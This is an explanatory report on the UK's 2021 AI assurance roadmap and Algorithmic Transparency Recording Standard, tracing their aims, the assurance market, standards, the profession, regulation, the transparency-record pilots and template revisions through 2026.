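# The UK's 2021 AI assurance roadmap and Algorithmic Transparency Standard

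## Why the government published the two documents, and what assurance and transparency mean

In late 2021 the United Kingdom government published two documents about trust in artificial intelligence (AI). On 29 November the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, issued the Algorithmic Transparency Standard, later renamed the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). It is a template for public bodies to describe the algorithmic tools they use. These tools are software, with or without AI, that supports or makes decisions or deals with the public. On 8 December the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government advisory body, published *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), a plan for an industry of independent firms that check AI systems. AI assurance means evaluating evidence on whether an AI system is trustworthy and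 communicating the result to the people who rely on it.

Both documents address the same problem, that people outside an organisation can seldom tell whether its software deserves their trust. The standard applied only to the public sector, while the roadmap covered the whole economy. The CDEI hoped to see a thriving assurance industry within five years, by December 2026.

### The bodies responsible

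In 2021 the CDEI was part of the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). It had specialist staff and a board of outside experts, and it gave advice but had no regulatory powers. It wrote the roadmap and helped to design the standard. The Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), a Cabinet Office unit in charge of the government's own digital, data and technology strategy, published the standard. The CDDO was only months old. Lord Agnew, the minister responsible, said in a written statement that it was created in January 2021 (Hansard, *Standard for Algorithmic Transparency*, 2021), but a press release from his department, the Cabinet Office, gives April (*UK government publishes pioneering standard for algorithmic transparency*).

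Both lines of work later passed to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), founded in 2023. By March 2024 the CDEI had become the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. Later that year the CDDO moved to DSIT along with the Government Digital Service (GDS), which went on to run the standard, according to BCS's *All change in government departments for the tech sector*. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, then broke up DSIT. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) assigns GDS to an enlarged DCMS, and DCMS's September organisation chart (2026) also shows it there, so the standard has probably moved there too. It is less clear which department is now responsible for AI assurance. The Cabinet Office's fact sheet doesn't list it, overall AI strategy now lies with the Cabinet Office, and the business department keeps AI growth and innovation.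 According to MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026), a few policy areas still had no settled department in September.

### The lead-up

In 2020 the pandemic kept British pupils from sitting their school exams, so an algorithm estimated their grades. It unfairly favoured pupils at private schools and held down results from publicly funded ones. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site about the standard, discusses this case alongside Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which generated false debts for people on benefits. The article argues that secrecy made such controversies worse, and that officials could have limited some of the harm by sharing information early and working with the public during testing.

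That is plausible, though the article offers no evidence for it beyond the cases themselves. The method of calculation skewed the grades, not the secrecy around it. Publishing the method would have helped only if an outsider had read it, found the fault and persuaded officials to act before the grades went out.

The CDEI's review of bias in algorithmic decision-making, published in November 2020, recommended that the government place a mandatory transparency duty on public bodies that use algorithms to support significant decisions affecting individuals. The duty would cover a tool that helps to decide who receives a benefit, but not one that sorts a department's incoming post.

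In its 2020 National Data Strategy, the government undertook only to work with leading organisations and explore what an effective mechanism for algorithmic transparency would look like. By 2021, the National AI Strategy announced that a standard for the public sector was in development. The strategy also promised the CDEI's roadmap and a white paper on AI regulation, in pursuit of an ambition to have "the most trusted and pro-innovation system for AI governance in the world".

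Transparency reporting was not yet compulsory when the government published the standard. In September 2021 the government had opened a consultation on data protection law, which proposed compulsory reporting by public authorities, government departments and government contractors. Lord Agnew told Parliament that the consultation had asked what the reports should contain and whether anyone should be exempt. It closed on 19 November. Ten days later, while officials were still reading the responses on compulsory reporting, the government released the standard as a template for several public bodies to try. A requirement to publish came only afterwards.

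The roadmap's origins were more commercial. Chris Philp, then the technology minister, described assurance in his foreword as a market-based complement to regulation and a possible multi-billion-pound industry. The CDEI took cyber security as its model, a sector that in 2019 employed 43,000 full-time workers in the UK and contributed nearly £4 billion to the economy. It also believed that a lack of trust was holding back the use of AI. In its survey of businesses, over a fifth of the organisations that planned to introduce AI but had not yet done so named uncertainty about regulation and legal responsibility as a barrier.

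The CDEI also made a technical argument in the longer version of the roadmap. AI systems act with some autonomy, so it is hard to say who should be held accountable when they cause harm. They are often too complex for the people affected to trace a decision to its causes. And because one system can operate across many social settings and countries at once, it is hard to settle whose values and rules should govern it. The CDEI argued that rules alone would not solve these problems, because someone also has to provide reliable information on whether organisations are following the rules.

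### Trust and trustworthiness

A system is trustworthy if it deserves people's trust, whether or not they actually trust it. The CDEI speaks of misplaced trust when people trust a system that does not deserve it, which leaves them exposed to whatever harm it does. Unjustified mistrust occurs when people refuse to trust a system that deserves it, and so miss its benefits. Justified trust means that people trust a system that deserves it. The CDEI has no name for the remaining case, in which people rightly distrust a bad system.

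If the goal is justified trust, a check that uncovers a bad system should lower trust in it, and by the CDEI's definition that check has succeeded. This conflicts slightly with ministers' case for the roadmap, which relied heavily on getting more organisations to adopt AI. If the policy were judged by adoption, the same check would count as a setback.

The CDEI identifies two obstacles to justified trust. The first, the information problem, is that an organisation has to evaluate reliably and consistently whether an AI system is trustworthy. Buyers and members of the public usually lack the access and specialist knowledge to do this themselves. The second, the communication problem, is that the evidence has to reach the people who need it at a level of detail they can use. Both problems need to be solved. A sound test report doesn't help a buyer who can't understand it, and a clear, attractive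 label on an untested product is worse than no label because it creates misplaced trust.

### The five elements of an assurance engagement

Investors cannot inspect a company's books, so an independent auditor inspects them and reports the findings. The CDEI took its account of an assurance engagement, meaning a single checking job, from accounting. An engagement has five elements: a relationship between three parties, an agreed subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient and appropriate evidence, and a conclusion.

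An invented example shows how they fit together. A council receives 10,000 benefit claims a month, 400 of which contain an error, and has enough staff to check 500. If officers picked 500 claims at random, they would find about 20 of the errors. A software company offers the council a tool that ranks claims by how likely they are to be wrong, and says the top 500 will include at least 200 of the 400 errors. The council cannot tell whether this is true, so it asks for an independent test before it buys.

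The three parties are the responsible party, which answers for the thing being examined (here the software company); the practitioner, which examines it (a testing firm); and the assurance user, which will rely on the result (the council). These roles can change from one engagement to the next. Once the council is running the tool, its claimants may want assurance about how the council uses it, which would make the council the responsible party and the claimants the assurance users.

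The subject matter has to be something the tester can identify and measure consistently, such as which claims the tool places in its top 500, rather than whether the tool is any good. The parties could instead have chosen a process, such as how the company corrects errors in the tool. The CDEI points out that established assurance industries differ on this. Some test performance directly, while others review procedures or make sure that accountable people have considered the right issues at the right time.

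The council sets two criteria, or benchmarks. At least 200 of the 400 errors must fall in the top 500. Among claims that contain no error, the share that the tool sends for checking must not differ by more than two percentage points between disabled claimants and everyone else. The first criterion comes from the company's sales pitch, but for the second, somebody had to decide to compare claimants by disability, count wrongly flagged claims and set the limit at two points. The CDEI accepts that deciding whether a particular decision is fair in its context calls for individual judgement, and that mathematical methods cannot guarantee that an AI system's outputs are fair.

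Evidence must be sufficient in quantity and appropriate, meaning relevant and reliable. The council's existing records are not appropriate because officers checked only claims that looked suspicious to them, so errors in the rest never came to light. A test on those records would measure how well the tool imitates the officers. The testing firm therefore asks the council to check every claim from one past month, which is as much work as twenty months of ordinary checking. Checking a random sample would take less work but leave more doubt, and much of the argument in a real engagement would be about how much the council is willing to spend to reduce that doubt.

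Once the firm has the full month's claims, it runs the tool. The top 500 claims contain 210 of the 400 errors, so the tool meets the first criterion. The other 290 are correct. The tool flags 120 of the 2,000 correct claims from disabled claimants, or 6 per cent, and 170 of the 7,600 correct claims from everyone else, or about 2.2 per cent. The gap is 3.8 percentage points, so the tool fails the second criterion.

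The firm concludes that, on this council's claims for that month, the tool found as many errors as its maker promised but singled out disabled claimants more than the council allows. The council can refuse the tool, ask for changes, or buy it knowing about this problem. It cannot treat the report as a general endorsement of the tool, because the firm has learned nothing about next year's claims, another council's claims, or anything left out of the criteria, such as how long a wrongly flagged claimant waits for the money.

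### How transparency differs

When the Cabinet Office launched the standard, it defined algorithmic transparency as being open about how algorithmic tools support decisions. Under the standard, the organisation that uses a tool describes it. If the invented council bought the ranking tool, its own staff would fill in the template with a short account of what the tool does and why, then more technical detail, and publish the result as a transparency record. Unlike assurance, this process involves no practitioner, criteria or conclusion, and nobody else has to check the record.

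So the tool could have assurance without transparency. Suppose the testing firm sends its report to the council in confidence, the company fixes the fault, a second test goes well, and the council starts using the tool to rank claims without telling anyone. Its managers now have good grounds for trusting the tool, but a claimant whose payment is late does not know that software selected the claim for checking, and so cannot object.

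The council could also have transparency without assurance. It could skip the test, buy the tool and publish a full record that repeats, in good faith, the company's figure of half of all errors. The claimant would benefit, because they could learn that the tool exists, what it is for and whether an officer reviews its output, and could ask the council awkward questions. Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that had campaigned for a public register of such tools, welcomed the standard as a step towards letting people know "what systems are in use, where and why". But the company's figure may be wrong, and the record would not mention the unequal treatment of disabled claimants, because nobody has checked for it.

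The government hoped that readers would do some of the checking. According to the Cabinet Office, publishing the information would empower experts and the public to provide external scrutiny. A statistician who read the council's record might well ask how often the tool flags correct claims, and whose claims those are. That scrutiny depends on somebody with the skill and time taking an interest in that council and that tool, whereas in an assurance engagement somebody has agreed to do the checking.

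The council could also combine assurance and transparency. It could attach the testing firm's conclusion to its transparency record, so that claimants see the 3.8-point gap and what the company did about it. Or it could hire the firm to check whether the record accurately describes what the tool does. Similarly, company directors publish accounts, and an outside auditor reports on whether readers can rely on them.

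## The assurance roadmap's six aims and how far each has been met

The CDEI argues that organisations and the public hold back from AI because they lack good reasons to trust it. In its view, buyers cannot check sellers' claims, and sellers' checks on their own products are not enough because sellers have an interest in the result. It concludes that an assurance industry, a market of independent checkers, can fill the gap, provided that technical standards, professional bodies, regulators and researchers support it.

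### Testing the argument

The evidence that mistrust holds back AI was weak. The CDEI pointed to its business survey, but the barrier it cited was uncertainty about regulation and legal responsibility, which is narrower than mistrust. A company may be sure that a recruitment tool works and still not know who is legally responsible if it discriminates. An assurance firm can tell the company whether the tool meets a given rule, but only Parliament, a regulator or a court can settle what the rule is and who is liable.

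Later experience also weakens this step. Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* says that adoption is now outpacing trust, and cites a 2025 survey in which only 17 per cent of Americans expected AI to have a positive impact on their country over the next 20 years. If organisations adopt AI whether or not people trust it, the better reason for assurance is that untrustworthy systems do harm, a reason the CDEI also gave.

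The claim that buyers cannot check for themselves is stronger. Some buyers, such as banks, have in-house teams to test their financial models, but most do not. However, a seller that refuses to show a buyer its model for fear of losing trade secrets may also refuse an independent tester.

The CDEI warned of "ethics washing" in sellers' own checks, in which companies commission assurance that helps their reputation but doesn't address the real risks. A company can do this with an outside firm as easily as with its own staff. If the software company in the benefits example, rather than the council, had commissioned the test, it could have left out the comparison by disability and still published an accurate report of how many errors its tool found.

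The CDEI acknowledged that even mature assurance systems fail. Volkswagen programmed its cars to show false emissions figures during tests. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave their highest rating to securities built from risky home loans, ignoring the chance that many borrowers would default together. The CDEI argued that such failures are the exception in a well-functioning system, and that preventing them takes continued scrutiny rather than "set-and-forget" testing. It also wanted clear requirements for every relevant risk, so that companies could not choose only the convenient ones.

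This is a reasonable reply, but the CDEI gave no evidence of how rare the exceptions are. The banks that issued the securities also paid the agencies to rate them. A market where AI companies pay their own checkers would have the same weakness, and more competition between checkers could make it worse if customers shop around for the most lenient one.

Some other tensions persist as an industry matures. Developers and the organisations that use their software each want the other to be accountable for the software's decisions. Good privacy practice is to collect little personal data, yet the council's testing firm could not have found the unequal treatment without knowing which claimants were disabled. Openness can also undermine checks, since claimants who know exactly what triggers one can fill in their forms to avoid it.

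### Matching the technique to the question

The CDEI set out a range of assurance techniques, from impact assessment, which relies heavily on judgement, to formal verification, which relies on mathematical proof. The right technique depends on how far people can observe and measure what they are assessing, and how far they agree on what counts as good.

Before the council buys its tool, it might carry out an impact assessment by asking staff and claimants what could go wrong, such as a late payment leaving somebody unable to pay the rent. A standard set of questions makes the assessment orderly, although nobody can measure harm before it happens. Canada requires government departments to answer 48 questions on risk and 33 on mitigation, and uses the answers to set an impact level for each automated decision system. Once the tool is in use, the council can reassess its effects in an impact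 evaluation.

Performance testing suits the claim that the tool finds half of all errors, because the tester can count the errors. A bias audit also involves counting, once somebody has set the acceptable gap between groups. A compliance auditor compares what the council does with the law or with the council's own procedures. In certification, an independent body attests that a product, organisation or person has met a published standard.

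Formal verification can prove that a property holds for every possible input, which testing a sample cannot do. It might prove that changing a claimant's name never changes the tool's score, but it could not prove that the ranking is fair. A tool with no record of anyone's disability can still single out disabled people through other details, such as the type of benefit they receive.

The CDEI warned against using these techniques on subjects they don't suit. A certificate without an agreed standard may give false confidence, as may a promise that a system will not harm society. A single formula for fairness would not suit both marketing and medicine. Even a well-run performance test shows only that a system meets its requirements, and the CDEI noted that most accidents involving software come from flawed requirements rather than coding or testing errors. It therefore recommended combining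 techniques and repeating them after the system goes into use.

### Demand

In 2021 the CDEI found limited demand for assurance, and most of it concerned risks to companies' reputations. It wanted everyone who builds, sells or uses AI to understand which risks they are accountable for, and to ask for evidence about all of them.

A year later, the CDEI's *Industry Temperature Check* reported on what was hindering companies' use of AI assurance, drawing on roundtables, interviews and an online survey. It concentrated on recruitment, where the main danger is discrimination; finance, where the main dangers are fraud and cyber attack; and self-driving and connected vehicles, where people could die. According to the CDEI's *From Roadmap to Reality* (2022), companies wanted help finding useful guidance. The CDEI responded by working with techUK, the technology industry's trade association, to collect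 case studies of assurance. These could help companies that already wanted assurance but didn't know where to start, though they gave other companies little reason to begin.

By 2026 there were more commercial reasons for companies to seek assurance. techUK's *One year on* (2026) reports that investors ask for assurance evidence before putting money into a company, insurers consider it when deciding what to cover, and buyers increasingly write AI governance into contracts. The report gives no figures, and many of techUK's members would gain from the trend, but these are the pressures the CDEI had hoped for.

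There has been less progress on accountability. According to *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, a guide from BCS, the professional body for computing, no single regulatory requirement determines who inside an organisation is responsible for AI assurance. The job may fall to the legal, technology, risk or audit team, or to several of them. Demand has probably grown a good deal since 2021, but the CDEI also wanted organisations to know what they were accountable for, and that part of the aim remains unmet.

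### The market

In 2021, the CDEI found that the AI assurance market was young and fragmented and mainly served developers. It wanted competing firms, large and small, to offer a full range of services to everyone who relies on AI.

The government's first analysis of the market, published in November 2024, suggests that it has grown. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) puts the industry's gross value added (the value of its output minus the goods and services it buys in) at £1.01 billion in 2024. The industry employed about 12,500 people. Its gross value added was roughly a quarter of that of cyber security, the CDEI's model, in 2019, and its workforce was a little under a third of the size. DSIT also found that the UK market was larger, relative to the economy, than those of the United States, Germany and France.

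The minister's foreword to the 2025 roadmap refers to over 524 companies operating in the market, while the introduction gives an estimate of 161 UK-based assurance firms. DSIT does not explain the difference. Going by the wording, the larger count probably includes foreign companies that operate in Britain, and the smaller one excludes them. If so, much of the industry that the CDEI hoped Britain would build belongs to companies based elsewhere. DSIT adds that third-party firms, which check other organisations' systems, make up a relatively small part of the market, so both figures overstate how many firms do the independent checking that the CDEI had in mind.

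The forecast of £18.8 billion by 2035 needs even more caution. It implies growth of about 30 per cent a year for eleven years, and DSIT makes it conditional on removing the barriers to AI adoption.

DSIT's main worry was the quality of assurance services. It found that firms struggled to hire people with the right skills and to get information about the systems they were checking, and that customers could not easily tell good services from bad. Certificates of competence in AI assurance existed, but no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service, issued them. DSIT also cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

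techUK says on its page for the *Digital Ethics Summit 2026* (2026) that a UK AI assurance industry has emerged. The government's figures on the industry's size support this, but the CDEI aimed for a "thriving and effective" industry, and nobody has shown that this one is effective.

### Technical standards

Without agreed technical standards, an auditor and a customer may disagree about what counts as a good result. The CDEI thought that universal thresholds for acceptable performance were unlikely, because an error rate that is tolerable in a shopping app may be dangerous in a hospital. It instead prioritised management standards, which describe how an organisation should run its AI work, and measurement standards, which define how to calculate something such as bias without setting acceptable limits.

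ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that was still a draft when the CDEI wrote its roadmap, was published in December 2023. Independent bodies can certify an organisation against it, and UKAS can accredit those bodies, or "check the checkers" in the CDEI's phrase. According to DSIT, UKAS was still piloting this accreditation in September 2025. A certificate shows that an organisation has suitable procedures for managing AI, but the software company in the council example could earn one and still sell a tool that treats disabled claimants unfairly.

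Progress on measurement has been slower. Standards exist for testing performance and auditing bias, and the British Standards Institution (BSI) uses one of them, ISO/IEC 24027, in its own algorithm audits. But DSIT found that many such standards were new and few organisations had adopted them. A year later, techUK still described the lack of common benchmarks and metrics as a gap. Without them, it is hard to compare one firm's findings with another's.

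The government also planned an AI Standards Hub to increase British influence over international standards, and the CDEI promised to advise on it. The hub now exists, with the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, as a founding partner. In January 2026 NPL announced that the hub would hold a global summit in Glasgow in March. After five years the UK has the hub and the management standard that the CDEI asked for, but not yet the common measurements.

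### The profession

Customers need a way to tell whether an assurance firm is competent. In 2021 the CDEI thought it was too early to choose how to do this, so it promised a forum of professional and accreditation bodies to work out the options. It suggested that accrediting particular services, such as certification schemes, would be a practical first step.

Four years later, DSIT chose to start with professionalisation instead. The 2025 roadmap compares three ways to raise quality. Professionalisation would certify or register individuals with the right skills. Process certification would give a quality mark to a method, such as a firm's procedure for bias audits. Accreditation would confirm that a whole firm is competent.

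DSIT judged the market too immature to benefit fully from process certification or accreditation. Certifying methods can be slow and expensive, taking six months to a year on average under Common Criteria, an established cyber security scheme. Certification might also fix today's methods in place while experts still disagree about them. Accreditation relies on technical standards that are few and narrow. Professionalisation depends less on settled standards, but it needs courses and qualifications that hardly exist. Research by DSIT and the Alan Turing Institute found no clear route into AI auditing, and firms were training their own auditors. It also found that auditors need to judge a system's wider effects on society as well as its technical compliance.

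The choice suited BCS, which had called for the registration of AI assurance professionals and says its recommendations feature throughout the 2025 roadmap. BCS now leads the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, which the government launched in June 2026 to lay the groundwork for a profession. BCS charges for membership and runs certification schemes, so it could benefit from the result. That doesn't make the choice wrong, and the consortium also includes UKAS, BSI, NPL and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which have different interests.

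In its first year, the consortium is due to produce a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics with a registration process, requirements on access to information, and recommendations on data standards and the profession's future. By late September 2026, techUK, which leads the consortium's industry advisory group, reported that work was under way on the code, the framework and the access requirements. There was still no agreed skills framework and no professional body to uphold standards. Of the six aims, this is the one the UK has most clearly missed. The consortium has hardly had time to finish anything, but it began nine months after the 2025 roadmap and four and a half years after the CDEI's, and the government has since broken up DSIT, the department that convened it.

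### Regulation

An auditor cannot check whether an AI system is fair until somebody says what fairness means in that setting. The council's limit of two percentage points is a requirement that an auditor can check. The CDEI wanted every regulator to turn its concerns about AI into checkable guidelines for its own sector. It pointed to early work by the Information Commissioner's Office, which was developing a framework for auditing AI, and by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which was updating its rules for software used as a medical device.

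The CDEI also gave reasons why this might be difficult. Regulators want specific rules they can enforce, but ministers may hesitate to set them because a premature rule might demand too little, or because they think some questions of fairness should be left to individual judgement.

Britain still regulates by sector, so the rules vary between industries. In healthcare, one of the CDEI's examples of good progress, they are still under discussion. On 10 September 2026 the MHRA published *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, a set of recommendations for a future regulatory framework. Some regulators have begun the practice that the CDEI wanted to see from all of them, but it has not become general within five years.

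### Independent research and the innovation fund

Outside researchers often find faults that companies miss. The CDEI gave the example of Joy Buolamwini, whose research at MIT exposed racial and gender bias in AI services from companies including Microsoft, IBM and Amazon. The CDEI wanted AI companies to give researchers a clear way to report problems and sometimes a reward, as good software companies do for people who find security flaws.

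Getting access to systems remains the main difficulty for both researchers and commercial assurance firms. To examine a system thoroughly, they may need its training data, inputs, outputs, algorithm and parameters, and records of how the organisation oversees and changes it. Published transparency records might supply some of this for public bodies' tools. DSIT found that companies feared giving away commercial secrets, and that some had never organised the information in a form they could share. One possible solution is a secure enclave, a protected computing environment where an outsider can test a system without exposing confidential material. The government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models, has piloted the idea with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

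Even the institute depends on companies' consent. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but point out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models. The institute's remit is also narrower than the CDEI's aim, because it studies security risks from the most advanced AI and would not normally examine a council's benefits software.

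The government has funded new testing methods. Its Fairness Innovation Challenge, which finished in March 2025, gave four teams a total of over £500,000 to develop bias audits for healthcare, recruitment, finance and higher education. The 2025 roadmap then announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for ways to check highly capable systems, with a first round of applications in spring 2026.

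Most of that money may already have been committed to one recipient. In January 2026 the government announced a Centre for AI Measurement at NPL, which ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* describes as part of the £11 million fund. According to DSIT's contract notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), NPL will receive £10.5 million before VAT over four years from April 2026, without a competition. The notice does not name the fund, but if the money comes from it, only about £500,000 remains for other recipients. The OECD's policy database entry, *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), listed no awards in July, and in September techUK was still discussing what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications".

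The centre's targets are modest for the price. It must produce at least three research outputs a year and take part in at least three joint research projects or industry events in total. Better measurement would also help with the gap in technical standards, but the centre is only starting. In September it asked for evidence on AI testing, due by 9 October, to help decide which problems to address first (Crick, 2026, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*).

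## What a transparency record contains and how the standard was tested

Unlike the roadmap, which depended on a market, the Algorithmic Transparency Standard depended on a form, so its designers had to decide what to ask public bodies and who would read the answers. In spring 2021, before writing the standard, the CDEI and the CDDO worked with the research company BritainThinks to find out what members of the public wanted to know.

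### What the public wanted to know

BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021) reports that the company recruited 36 people, 32 of whom completed the study. The company sought a mix of ages, regions, digital skills and levels of trust in institutions rather than a representative sample, and warned against generalising from the figures. Almost no participants knew that public bodies used algorithms, so the researchers introduced the subject in stages between 9 April and 7 May, through video discussions and an online forum. Participants helped to design a page of information only in the last stage. The CDEI's *Engaging with the public about algorithmic transparency in the public sector* (2021) gives the total time spent with them as over five hours.

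On average, the participants rated their trust at 3.9 out of 10 for software that scores job applicants' video interviews, 4.7 for software that helps police decide where to send officers, and 7.5 for cameras that check number plates in a car park. They wanted more information, and earlier, about uses that seemed more likely to go wrong or to do serious harm.

Participants ranked nine kinds of information. They put how a tool works and why an organisation uses it almost level at the top, and technical details and the involvement of outside companies last. Contact details came sixth, but participants gave them much more weight once they began designing pages, because people need to know where to send complaints. They also asked for evidence that a tool works, such as trial results.

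Participants wanted everything to be public but did not want to read it all, so they split the information into two tiers. Tier one was a short notice that would reach people before or while they dealt with a tool, such as a sign at a car park entrance. Tier two was the full information on a website, where participants expected journalists and researchers to read it on their behalf.

The standard kept the two tiers but dropped the notice. The CDDO's *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard?* (2021) describes Tier 1 as basic information for non-experts and Tier 2 as more detail for specialists. Public bodies publish both on GOV.UK, but the standard doesn't require them to send the Tier 1 summary to the people affected. A job applicant would have to suspect that software had scored the interview and then look for the record. BritainThinks had expected publication alone to do little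 for public knowledge or trust, because few people would know to look.

### One record, part by part

The first template, in the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Standard v1.1* (2021), has four fields in Tier 1 and 33 in Tier 2. A record that the Food Standards Agency (FSA) published in July 2022 shows how they work. It describes a tool the agency commissioned to predict which food businesses were likely to break hygiene rules. Local authority officers inspect these businesses and give them hygiene ratings, and the number waiting for an inspection had been growing since the start of the pandemic. The legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells quotes the record at length in *Algorithmic transparency*.

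In Tier 1, the organisation gives the tool's name, a plain description of how and why it uses the tool, a contact email and, optionally, a link to further information. A café owner who reads the FSA's record learns that the tool helps local authorities choose which businesses to inspect first, that authorities need not use it, and that an officer's inspection always determines the final rating.

In the first part of Tier 2, the organisation gives the responsible team, the job title of the senior official responsible, and any outside supplier, including the supplier's role and access to government data. The FSA disclosed that the company that developed its tool had also been engaged to assess the tool's risks and fairness, so a reader familiar with assurance would notice that the company was checking its own product.

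The next fields cover the tool's purpose, its expected benefits, any alternatives without an algorithm, the type of model, how often people use it, its stage of development and its maintenance. The FSA's tool uses LightGBM, a machine learning method that combines many simple decision trees. Local authorities had been trying it out since April 2022, and the agency had not yet set a maintenance schedule.

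Under oversight, the organisation explains what information the tool gives officials, which decisions people still make, what training they need and how the public can appeal. The FSA told local authorities never to use the tool in place of inspections, and expected officers to combine its predictions with their own knowledge of local businesses. A business can challenge its hygiene rating through the existing appeals procedure. But the tool is meant to change only the order of inspections, and the procedure doesn't help a business that objects to its place in that order.

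The data fields record where the data came from, why it was originally collected, and who can see it. The FSA trained its model on its own ratings, the 2011 census and data from HERE, a mapping company. The census figures probably describe neighbourhoods, so a reader might ask whether the tool predicts worse hygiene for cafés in poorer areas.

The last part of Tier 2 covers impact assessments and risks. The FSA listed three assessments, which covered responsible AI risks, effects on stakeholders, and privacy. It acknowledged that the model might consistently score some types of business lower and that a predicted rating might influence the inspector who saw it, so it planned to monitor the tool for bias and issue guidance on proper use.

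The café owner still has no assurance that the predictions are any good. The template had no field for error rates, so the agency did not have to disclose how many dirty kitchens the tool had sent to the back of the queue. It also had no field for the tool's cost. Only 19 of the 37 fields were marked as compulsory. An organisation had to name the risks, for example, but did not have to describe them or explain how it had reduced them.

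### The pilots

From January 2022 the CDDO and the CDEI tested the template with volunteer teams. The CDEI's *Piloting the UK algorithmic transparency standard* (2022) describes how each team had an introductory session and a workshop, wrote a first draft with help from officials, discussed the experience at a second workshop and then published its record. More than ten teams took part, according to *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, a case study that British officials supplied to the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation.

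The pilots had produced six records by early 2023. Besides the FSA's, they were:

- GOV.UK's Related Links, which suggests other pages to visitors on the government's website.
- QCovid, a tool from the health department and NHS Digital that estimates a patient's risk of serious illness or death from COVID-19.
- An email sorter at the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator.
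- Hampshire and Thames Valley Police's tool for assessing the risk of domestic abuse, known as DARAT.
- West Midlands Police's exploratory analysis of sexual convictions.

Bristol City Council, The National Archives and Police Scotland also took part, but none of these first six records came from them. The officials worried that the pilots would include too few high-impact tools. QCovid was the clearest example of such a tool in the pilots. In February 2021, an earlier version had helped the government decide which patients to vaccinate first and advise to stay at home. By 2022, doctors were using a revised version to discuss risk with individual patients. Sanchez-Graells found the single record covering both uses hard to follow, since a wrong score could have very different consequences in each.

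Teams generally supported the idea of the standard but were unsure how much detail to give, who should fill in the template and when. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023, later updated), a guide for public bodies, says that most teams need three to five hours to write a record once they have the information. Gathering the information can take much longer because it may involve suppliers, data scientists, lawyers, press officers and senior managers.

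In February and March 2022, Zilka, Ashurst and colleagues interviewed ten people from police organisations and six from companies that work with them for *Exploring Police Perspectives on Algorithmic Transparency*. The interviewees couldn't tell which tools the standard covered, and some feared that a record would alarm the public without answering people's questions. One officer remarked that an accuracy of 60 per cent "doesn't sound very good at all". Most still thought that the benefits would outweigh the risks if the government dealt with these problems. The researchers point out that the participants had volunteered, so they may have been unusually favourable to openness. In September 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology answered a request for every police submission by listing only the two records from the pilots (*Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*,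 2024).

### How the template changed

In October 2022 the CDDO and the CDEI posted a revised draft on GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss files. The CDEI's *Developing the Algorithmic Transparency Standard in the open* (2022) lists the changes. Teams could now explain a tool in a single longer description. New fields covered how complete and representative the data was and how the model performed. The draft also added publication and revision dates. Such dates would have helped readers of the FSA's record, which contained the same paragraph twice, dated February in one place and June in the other.

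The performance field partly addressed the lack of error rates, but it left each team to explain which measures it used. Suppose 1,000 cafés are waiting for inspection and 50 are dirty. A tool that predicts that all 1,000 are clean is right 95 per cent of the time but finds none of the dirty ones. A team could truthfully report 95 per cent accuracy. The officer's 60 per cent could mislead in the opposite direction, because a tool with that accuracy might still do better than the method it replaced.

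The government published the revised version, by then called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, in January 2023. The accompanying guidance was fuller and advised teams to start a record while developing a tool and to publish the record when they began a pilot or put the tool into use.

In March 2024, the Responsible Tech Adoption Unit's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2024) announced a template that more clearly separated information about models from information about datasets. This suited ready-made models, which different organisations may use for different tasks. The unit, formerly the CDEI, also moved the template into a spreadsheet that showed users their progress. It invited teams to complete their records in groups, over about nine weeks.

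The fourth version followed in May 2025. According to GDS's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), it had clearer questions and separated the data used to develop a model from the data the model handles in operation. A department that buys a language model may know little about its training text, but it should know which letters or applications its staff put into the model. GDS also planned to assess over the following year whether existing records were achieving the standard's original aims.

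*Designing transparency for government AI* reports that Estonia's government translated the template and ran a pilot under a technology partnership with the UK. It also describes a review by DSIT and CEIMIA, a Montreal centre that supports the experts of the Global Partnership on AI, an international body. The review followed a 2024 study of transparency schemes in Chile, the European Union and the UK, and some of the experts from that study contributed. The article does not describe the review's recommendations, which the UK government was still considering in 2026 for a future version.

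### Whether describing a tool makes anyone accountable

To hold a public body accountable, someone has to obtain an explanation, judge it and be able to make the body act. A transparency record mostly helps with the explanation. The Open Government Partnership's *State of the Evidence Algorithmic Transparency* (2023) endorses the distinction between transparency and accountability, and cites the researcher danah boyd's essay "Transparency ≠ Accountability".

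Kingsman, Kazim and colleagues (2022), in *Public sector AI transparency standard*, still argue for starting with transparency. They argue that an organisation that must describe its risks in public will feel pressure to manage them properly, and that organisations may compete to show good practice. Seven of the eight authors worked at Holistic AI, which sells AI governance and auditing services, and two of those seven were also at University College London. The eighth worked at Unilever. Holistic AI could gain from the standards they recommend, although they declared no competing interests. They made these predictions before anyone had published a record.

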